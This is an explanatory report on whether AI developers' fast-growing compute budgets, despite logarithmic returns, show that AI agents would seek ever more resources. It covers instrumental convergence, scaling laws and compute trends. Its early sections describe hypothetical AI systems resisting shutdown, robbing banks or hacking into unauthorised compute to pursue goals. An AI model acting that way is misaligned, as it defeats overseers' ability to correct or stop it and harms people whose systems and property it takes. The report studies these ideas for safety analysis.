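# Do AI developers' rising compute budgets show that actors with logarithmic returns want exponentially more resources?

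## What is AI developers' spending on compute supposed to show?

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication, or by the chips and electric power that supply it. In training, computers run large amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total this takes before any customer uses the model. Inference means running the finished model, for customers or inside the company, and each answer uses additional compute.

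Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train models at or near the largest scale of their time. Since about 2020 they have increased their training compute several-fold each year. Their models have improved a great deal, but on many tests the score rises by a roughly constant amount each time compute doubles, so each new gain takes as much extra compute as the developer was already using. Most buyers would cut back if a product became more expensive in this way, but these developers have raised their budgets.

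AI developers' spending on compute bears on the AI safety question of whether a very capable AI system with its own goals would keep gathering resources or stop at some comfortable amount. The developers seem to have kept going despite falling returns, which look like a reason to stop, so such a system might also keep going.

### Why an AI system might seek resources at all

Stephen Omohundro gave the question its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a conference talk the same year, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he assumed only that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to bring about its goal. The robot can't play chess if someone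 switches it off, so it will resist being switched off. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, so it will try to get more of them, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it harms in the process.

In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), such a robot needs computation to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also has a reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

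The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, which he called instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Agents value final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as means. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes acquiring resources, self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning and better technology. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, reports that by his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took the thesis as a reason to think that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a machine superintelligence. Other philosophers have pushed back. Gallow used decision theory to examine whether the thesis holds even for an agent with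 randomly selected desires, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the arguments for power-seeking AI that rest on it.

Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns to keep out of trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do so. An urge may push an agent to acquire more whatever the price, but an instrumental reason is only as strong as the expected gain minus its cost. The chess robot example shows that more compute would help the robot, but how much it would buy depends on how fast the benefit shrinks as it acquires more.

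### Logarithmic returns and hard ceilings

Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of a resource adds the same benefit. If going from 1 unit to 2 adds one point, so does going from 2 to 4 or from 1,000 to 2,000, and *R* units bring log₂ *R* points. Gaining the tenth point means going from 512 units to 1,024, and gaining the twentieth means going from about half a million to about a million. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on how much extra thinking improves a decision, also gives the relation in reverse, with the cost of inputs exponential in the quality of the output.

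On this curve, each additional unit adds less than the one before. The second unit adds a full point, while the 1,001st adds about 0.0014 of a point. But the benefit never falls to zero, and an agent with enough units could reach any score.

When the benefit of a resource has a hard ceiling, more of it adds nothing past a certain amount. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses oxygen as its example. A diver with failing gear will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps an ever-growing stockpile of canisters at home. A benefit can also fall between logarithmic returns and a hard ceiling, approaching a limit without reaching it, as the probability of having finished a task approaches 1.

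| Benefit from *R* units | Gain from 1 to 2 units | Gain from 1,000 to 2,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ *R* (logarithmic) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − 1/*R* (approaches a limit of 1) | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| *R* up to 10 units, then flat (hard ceiling) | 1 | 0 |

An agent outside the top row can also go on acquiring resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep checking, and acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. So even when the benefit of resources has a limit, an agent can go on acquiring them forever if it gives up nothing to get them. If it has to give up a lot, it may stop even when the benefit has no limit.

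### Restraint or appetite

People draw two opposite conclusions from falling returns. One, which this report calls the restraint inference, is that an agent whose gains keep shrinking will lose interest in more resources and settle for a moderate amount. *Strengthening the Argument for Intrinsic AI Safety*, an online essay, similarly argues that extra intelligence brings less and less power, that extra power has less and less effect on the world, and that AI systems would therefore choose cooperation over rebellion and takeover. It also argues that takeover is less likely to succeed.

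Logarithmic returns do make an agent much more cautious about gambles. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 units and has a chance to seize a million, but will drop to a single unit if the attempt fails. If its benefit rises in proportion to its holdings, it should try if the chance of success is at least about one in a thousand. If its benefit is logarithmic, it has about 10 points now, and would have about 20 after a success and none after a failure, so it should try only if the chance is at least one in two. But it still prefers a million units to a thousand, and will take them if it can do so safely and with little effort.

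Writers who want an AI system to stop acquiring resources tend to propose returns that come closer to a ceiling than logarithmic returns do. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested building systems whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy, so that the systems would gain little by fighting humanity rather than cooperating. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* likewise treats agents with an "easily satiable" utility function (the rule that scores how desirable each outcome is) as exceptions to the general tendency of utility maximisers to seek control of everything.

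The appetite inference starts from the same logarithmic curve. Each equal gain in benefit requires doubling the agent's resources, so an agent that wants one such gain every year needs its resources to grow exponentially. On this view, diminishing returns increase the agent's demand, because each improvement requires so many more resources.

The inference from logarithmic returns to an exponentially growing appetite for resources leaves out how much the agent would give up for each additional point. Suppose an agent gains one point each time it doubles its resources, can acquire them only in whole doublings, and would give up at most 100 units' worth of other things for a point. It will go from 64 units to 128, since that means giving up 64, but it won't go from 128 to 256, since that means giving up 128. It would continue only if each point became more valuable to it or if it had to give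 up less for each unit, a condition that a later section derives in full.

Bostrom's own case for unlimited acquisition relies on resources becoming easier to acquire. He rejected the supposition that a superintelligence without social rivals would want only enough to run its mind and perhaps some virtual reality. That supposition rests on how much human wealth-seeking is about status and influence. He argued that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, from faster thinking to backup systems and defences. He also argued that once self-reproducing space probes existed, a single successful launch would open up much of the universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were worth little. He wrote that the process might go on indefinitely "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns".

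The page by Yudkowsky and Soares's project reaches a similar conclusion by considering agents with many goals. If even one of an agent's preferences never satiates, their sum never satiates either. Even an AI system that wanted only a red car could use more resources to make sure that the car was red and to defend it from anyone who might paint it blue. If Anyone Builds It thus gives good grounds for doubting that hard ceilings are common among agents with many goals. It gives weaker grounds for expecting an agent to use a lot of resources for small remaining benefits, and its human comparisons involve opportunities that look easy and inexpensive.

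### The argument from the developers

Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about imaginary agents. The developers are real, and an observed case of actors who face logarithmic returns and keep multiplying their resources would be worth having. There appears to be no canonical paper that makes the whole argument from their spending to the behaviour of AI agents. Put together from its parts, it has five premises:

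1. Frontier developers are goal-directed: they act in ways that they expect to serve some end, such as profit or more capable AI. The section on what carries over from a company to an AI agent tests this.
2. Their returns to compute are logarithmic. The section on whether each doubling of compute brings the same gain tests this.
3. They multiply their compute every year. The next section, on the growth of training compute, tests this.
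4. They do so because of their goals and their returns, and special circumstances do not account for it. Four sections bear on this: when an actor with logarithmic returns keeps multiplying its resources, how much commercial value explains, how much competition explains, and whether people in other fields behave the same way.
5. An AI agent would resemble them in the relevant respects. The section on what carries over tests this as well.

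AI developers' spending on compute is supposed to show that an AI agent with logarithmic returns would also keep multiplying its resources. In its modest form, the argument denies only that falling returns always make an actor stop. If the restraint inference makes that universal claim, a single clear counterexample refutes it, and the developers might be one. A more ambitious form holds that logarithmic returns generally make actors want exponentially more resources. Showing that would take evidence from far more than a handful of companies in one industry.

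*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), which the philosopher Toby Ord wrote for the research organisation Forethought, offers the clearest published support for premises 2 and 3. It discusses a chart that OpenAI released with o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The chart shows o1's accuracy on mathematics problems for elite high-school students rising steadily with compute, both in training and at inference. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so equal gains in accuracy take exponentially more compute. Ord noted that computer scientists usually read such a pattern as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least intractable by the method in use. The developers scaled up anyway, by about fourfold a year according to estimates he quoted from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

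Ord's explanation for this counts against premise 4. He argued that a large company could still afford the sums, and that the prize, which might include replacing more than half of all human labour, could justify very high costs. He added that financial returns may rise much faster than technical scores. If they rise more than proportionally with compute, each extra dollar earns more than the last, and one would expect a few companies to invest as much as they can. Ord drew no conclusion about how AI agents would behave.

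Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered the same two-part picture in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the social and economic value of each linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His second claim is hard to reconcile with premise 2. If the intelligence gained from each doubling of compute only doubled the value, returns in money would be proportional to spending. If value rose super-exponentially, returns would grow faster than spending. On Altman's account, then, developers have logarithmic returns in intelligence but not in money, which makes them a poor example of actors who keep spending despite falling returns. His account is also a chief executive's case for investment in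 his own field, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI justifies its spending than of what the spending will earn.

For premise 5, *Why AIs aren't power-seeking yet* describes one way AI agents could come to resemble companies. People will want agents that can run businesses and raise profits, and will train them for it. To do this well, an agent must be able and disposed to acquire and guard resources. Long projects could also give agents a reason to seek resources. For example, an agent with two years to find a cancer cure might gain by spending the first few days hacking its way to unauthorised compute, since the extra capacity would save many times that much time later. Because this argument rests on training and long projects, it would apply whether or not the agent's returns were logarithmic. Even if it is right, it supports the likeness between companies and agents but doesn't show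 that falling returns drive either of them.

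## How fast has spending on training compute grown?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, last updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models, the kind of AI model that powers ChatGPT, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI puts the total rise at about 10,000-fold. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which over five years compounds to between about 1,000-fold and nearly 8,000-fold.

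A model's training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieved, and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates any of these figures the developer hasn't disclosed. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time for models that ranked among the five largest when they were released. In an analysis of growth since 2018, Epoch found similar slopes for the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models, so the cut-off matters little.

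The method selects models for their size, so it can miss developers that stop scaling up. If a developer decided that falling returns no longer justified a bigger run, its next model would fall outside the top five, and another company's model would take its place. The trend is therefore good evidence that the largest runs kept growing, but weaker evidence that each company kept multiplying the size of its own runs.

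### Extra dollars and cheaper chips

Part of the fivefold annual growth in training compute came from better chips rather than higher spending. Epoch estimates that the cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year and that price-performance, the compute a dollar of chips buys, has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives about 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. That is about 2.4 doublings a year, of which higher spending accounts for about 1.8, or three-quarters, and cheaper compute for about 0.6.

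The match is rough because the price-performance figure starts three years after the compute figure. Epoch AI also found that price-performance rose unevenly, growing only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. During the slow period, almost all growth in compute had to come from larger budgets. The price-performance estimate also uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and real training runs fall well short of those.

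The cost figure, 3.5-fold a year, is the less certain of the two. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, using amortised costs, which count only the part of the chips' working life that a run uses up. In a chart by Dror Poleg, which is based on Epoch's database and runs to July 2026, the cost of the most expensive known run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At 3.5-fold a year, it would have risen more than fortyfold in three years. Either budgets for single runs have grown more slowly since GPT-4, or Epoch has no cost estimates for the most expensive recent runs. Poleg notes that the database covers only some models, which makes the second explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the first.

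Longer training runs account for another part of the growth. Epoch's analysis of growth since 2018 attributed 1.69-fold a year to more chips, 1.53-fold to longer runs and 1.41-fold to faster chips. These multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute over the same period, because Epoch lacked some figures for some models. This split overlaps with the split between higher spending and cheaper compute. More chips and longer runs both cost more money, so they belong mostly to the 3.5-fold growth in cost.

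### Final runs, research, whole companies and the world

The fivefold figure describes only the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. Developers' research compute, their total compute, and the world's supply of AI chips have also grown quickly, but at different rates.

Before a final run, a developer runs smaller experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed this spending when they went public in Hong Kong. Final runs took an estimated 12.3% of Z.ai's research compute spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's in 2024, according to an earlier Epoch estimate.

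To calculate these shares, Denain and Wu had to convert FLOP into dollars. They divided a run's FLOP by the speed the chips achieved to get chip-hours, then multiplied by an hourly rent. For ordinary training, they assumed that chips reached 15% to 35% of peak speed and rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could cost from about $12 million to about $56 million, so outsiders face almost a fivefold range in cost even when a developer publishes its exact FLOP total. Denain and Wu also warned that their shares measure spending, not FLOP. Chips are idle more often during research than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars.

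A developer's total compute also includes inference. OpenAI's total was split roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. This growth is better evidence for the argument based on developers' compute budgets than the trend in the largest models, because it follows one company over time.

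Epoch AI estimates that the world's new compute, measured as the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy chips.

| Quantity | What it includes | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The run that produces a released model | About 5-fold a year since 2020, among the largest language models |
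| Research compute | Final runs, experiments, artificial data, unreleased models | OpenAI's spending: about $5 billion in 2024, a projected $9 billion or so in 2025 |
| A developer's total | Research and inference | OpenAI: about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| World's new chips | AI chips sold to all buyers in a quarter | About 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |

### How developers outgrew the supply of chips

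Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as developers take a larger share of the chips or use them for longer. Leading developers have done both.

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to tentative estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to other developers, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Most of the world's compute was therefore still available to buyers willing to outbid its current users. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled.

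Epoch considered what happens if that gap persists. Suppose two developers hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it passes 80% in five years and would exceed 100% in six. Before then, either their growth must slow to match the growth of supply or supply must grow faster. Epoch calculated that supply could keep up with fourfold growth only if the industry more than doubled its investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thought this feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

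Supply has physical limits too. Epoch AI found that in 2025 manufacturers could make enough of the processors themselves but were short of high-speed memory and of the advanced packaging that joins the two in one unit. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes use, takes around two years to build.

Developers also can't keep lengthening their runs. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. That growth should stop once runs last around nine months, because a long run ties a developer to the technology it started with. A developer that waits can start with cheaper chips and with better algorithms that reach the same performance with less compute.

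Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and technology improves at a steady exponential rate *g*. A run of length *T* gets *T* units of chip time, but by the end its technology is only e^(−*gT*) times as good as the latest, so its useful compute is *T*·e^(−*gT*). This is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch estimates that better methods bring a threefold gain each year and cheaper chips a 1.35-fold gain, or about fourfold together. Then *g* = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's central estimate. On current trends the largest runs will reach this length in about May 2027, though Epoch's 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

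If runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth becomes about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster. They have some room to do this by giving a single run a much larger share of their chips, since final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. But a run can't use more than all of a developer's chips. Once a developer has used up these sources of extra growth, its runs can grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, they would double every nine months instead of every five.

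### The money behind the supply

Most of the money for new AI chips comes from a few large technology companies. Some of them train frontier models, and most rent chips to developers that do. They report this spending as capital expenditure (capex), the category for long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Amazon expects to spend the most, about $220 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives slightly different totals of $207 billion for the quarter and close to $750 billion for the year.

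These sums are much larger than what anyone spends on training because they also pay for computers that serve cloud customers and rank posts and advertisements at Meta. Their growth still fits the growth in chip sales. Spending that rises 84% a year, on chips that give 49% more compute per dollar each year, buys about 2.7 times as much compute each year, close to the 2.5-fold growth in sales.

In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies invested $496.7 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash they took in from their operations, according to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had invested $257.4 billion out of $401.7 billion, or under two-thirds. Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares,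 and Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after they announced their results. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If the forecast covers the same four companies, that would be about 1.6 times their 2026 spending, a slower rise than in 2026.

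### The GPT-5 exception and the 2026 models

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each new whole-numbered GPT model, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, departed from that trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on trend, for the first stage of training alone. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

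OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of text and then post-train it on narrower tasks. Until about 2024, they typically spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New post-training methods, used in o1 and similar models, then let them match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's round-number illustration, performance that had taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be reached with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

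OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch's researchers think it lacked the time, experiments and training data to do this well, and that rivals' progress made it hard to wait. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. With GPT-5, OpenAI used less compute for one model when it could get the same result with less, but it used more overall, so GPT-5 isn't evidence that the company had all the compute it wanted.

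The episode also shows that the largest models weren't always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the strongest models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest runs would have grown more than fiftyfold in that time at a rate of fivefold a year. Some much larger models appeared, but they weren't clearly better than rivals' smaller ones. The fivefold trend measures the most compute anyone was willing to use on a run, which for much of that period was far more than the strongest models needed.

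Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's statements fit that prediction. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI described the training run for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its largest ever. OpenAI said the run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, at a site in Texas. But the number of chips doesn't give the total FLOP, which also depends on how long the run lasted, and OpenAI's "largest" could refer to the number of chips.

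Outsiders don't know whether the fivefold trend has continued in 2026. Epoch had only limited data on the leading companies' unpublished models after early 2025. As of mid-2026, the largest training run it knew of was still xAI's for Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the fivefold trend, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size may have taken place, but no public estimate confirms it.

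## Does each doubling of compute bring the same gain?

Premise 2 of the argument from the developers is that their returns to compute are logarithmic. The longest-running evidence on this comes from pre-training, where researchers have measured how a model's error falls as compute grows.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers measure its error by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 5% chance would have a loss of about 3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

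Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to the resources used:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *C* is compute, split optimally between model size and training text, and *C*₀ is a constant. Each doubling cuts the remaining loss by about 3.4%, since 2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966. Halving the loss takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the formula at the largest scales they tried, though they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

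In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord called this "poor but predictable scaling". He defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, and on that definition the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord also pointed out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which by the 2020 formula lowers the loss by only 19%. People still found each new model much better than the last, so a modest fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

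Kaplan's team recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher with the same compute budget, so dividing compute better improved performance without any increase in compute.

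Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula with a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. This floor exists because even an ideal model can't always know which word a writer will choose. Hoffmann's team estimated it at 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the team's data points from the colours in one of its charts and got a floor of 1.82, with exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

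With those exponents and the best split of compute, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.18, so it halves about every 5.6 doublings. That is far fewer than 20, but little loss is left above the floor. At Chinchilla's scale, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor. The next doubling would remove 0.018, and the tenth would remove 0.006. Measured by loss, the returns to pre-training fall off faster than logarithmic returns do. Ord reached a similar conclusion from the curve in Hoffmann's paper, which bends where a power law would be straight.

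These numbers are uncertain at today's scales. The formula comes from models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the two estimates of the floor differ by 0.12, which is most of the 0.16 by which Chinchilla's loss still exceeded the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form of such laws, including the floor, and treats them as local fits whose slopes can change from one range to another.

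### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers have since put much of their effort into two other uses of compute. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, such as for a correct answer. In inference scaling, the finished model works on each problem for longer.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* shows that the straight line for inference compute on OpenAI's o1 chart is steeper than the one for RL compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so each doubling added about nine percentage points for inference compute and about five for RL compute. At that rate, RL compute must increase 10,000-fold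 to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. OpenAI's chart for o3, the next model, fits this: accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's chart suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT model to the next would take about a million times more RL compute, which he thought infeasible.

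The slope for RL is estimated from a few data points from one company and can vary a lot with the training algorithm, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In experiments at much smaller scale, one RL algorithm gained more than twice as much per doubling of compute as another. Ord's earlier essay claims that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every level of performance by a constant factor, without changing the shape of the curve. But if algorithms can also change the slope, a developer that finds a better one gains more from each later doubling too.

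It is also unclear how long the straight lines last. In the experiments of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the share of problems a model solved followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then flattening towards a ceiling that differed between methods. The middle of an S-curve looks much like logarithmic returns. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a logarithmic line to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both matched almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly double the compute. The run that trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic line. The run that mixed in coding problems levelled off, and the logarithmic line increasingly overestimated its scores. Two runs of one 14-billion-parameter model are too few to show which outcome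 is typical, but they show that a good logarithmic fit so far doesn't reliably predict the gain from the next doubling.

### Why many unlike problems give logarithmic returns

Logarithmic returns also appear outside AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many disparate problems, such as a research field. The problems should be one-off, and the resources needed to solve them should range over several orders of magnitude. People then solve the problems that need the fewest resources first.

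Suppose a field has ten problems that take 1 unit of compute each to solve, ten that take 2, ten that take 4, and so on. Solving the first five groups takes 310 units, and solving the sixth takes another 320. Total compute must roughly double for every ten further solutions.

Cotton-Barratt called this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation. He expected returns to be better than logarithmic at the start of a field and worse near its end, when few problems are left. One study he cited measured the share of contributors who were first-rate, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. He doubted that such counts measure progress well.

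A benchmark is also a collection of different problems that range from easy to very hard, which may be why scores often rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute and flatten when few unsolved problems remain. The comparison is loose because people in Cotton-Barratt's model spend resources on each problem separately, while a training run improves an AI model on many problems at once.

His law can be tested because it implies that if resources grow exponentially, output grows linearly over time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reasoned in the other direction in 1978. He saw first-rate scientific discoveries arriving at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, and inferred that returns were logarithmic. AI developers' compute has grown exponentially while the best-known index of AI capability has risen linearly, so one might infer logarithmic returns here too.

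### Points per doubling

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first o1 reasoning models. Fivefold annual growth in training compute is about 2.3 doublings a year. If training compute accounts for the entire rise, each doubling has added about 6 points.

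Training compute isn't the only source of these gains. Better methods add a threefold gain each year. Counting that as extra compute raises annual growth from fivefold to fifteenfold, or 3.9 doublings, and lowers the gain per doubling to about 3.6 points. Inference compute has grown too. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes most of the recent improvement to models that think for longer, and training compute doesn't include the compute they use to do so.

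The gain per doubling from o1 to o3 depends heavily on which compute one counts. Epoch scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, a gain of 4.4 points. RL compute rose about tenfold between them, or 3.3 doublings, which makes 1.3 points per doubling. On Ord's illustrative figures, total training compute rose by only about 9%, or an eighth of a doubling, which would make about 36 points per doubling. Neither rate can be assumed to hold for other doublings. RL was a small enough share of total compute that the developer could increase it tenfold while adding little to the total.

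The gain per doubling has also changed as methods changed. For non-reasoning models, Epoch AI's trend is 6 points a year, or 2.6 points per doubling of training compute by the same division. A developer that moved from non-reasoning to reasoning models got more than twice as much from each doubling, at least on this index. Epoch AI finds a similar increase when it splits the record by date, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 after, but warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

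Growth in compute is also uncertain, because the fivefold trend follows the largest runs, which often didn't produce the strongest models. If the compute behind the top scores grew more slowly than the trend, these figures understate the points gained from each doubling.

### The answer depends on the scale

All of this assumes that going from 130 to 140 on the index is as big an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary. It chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the index has no maximum. The online essay *General capability* argues that no measure of capability has a natural scale. It compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, so an increase from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same size as one from 115 to 130.

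The 2020 scaling law shows how much this matters. Take Kaplan's formula from a loss of 6 down to 3, the 20 doublings that Ord used as his example, and measure the same improvement in four ways:

| How to measure the improvement | Gain from the 1st doubling | Gain from the 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the loss | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Halvings of the loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rise in Ord's accuracy (1 divided by loss) | 0.006 | 0.011 |
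| Rise in the typical probability given to the right token | 0.06 percentage points | 0.50 percentage points |

The gains shrink by half, stay constant, double or grow about ninefold depending on the scale, though every row uses the same models and compute. (The typical probability is the geometric mean, e^(−*L*).) Only the second row has logarithmic returns. As long as more compute never makes performance worse, one can always find a scale on which returns are logarithmic by labelling each level of performance with the number of doublings it took to reach. So the claim that returns are logarithmic is informative only if something other than the compute curve determines the scale.

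It does on some measures. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which concerns RL agents outside language modelling, reports that each doubling of training compute raises an agent's Elo rating by the same amount. But Elo ratings measure the odds of beating opponents on a logarithmic scale, so the odds themselves grow as a power of compute. An agent that cared about the odds would not have logarithmic returns to compute.

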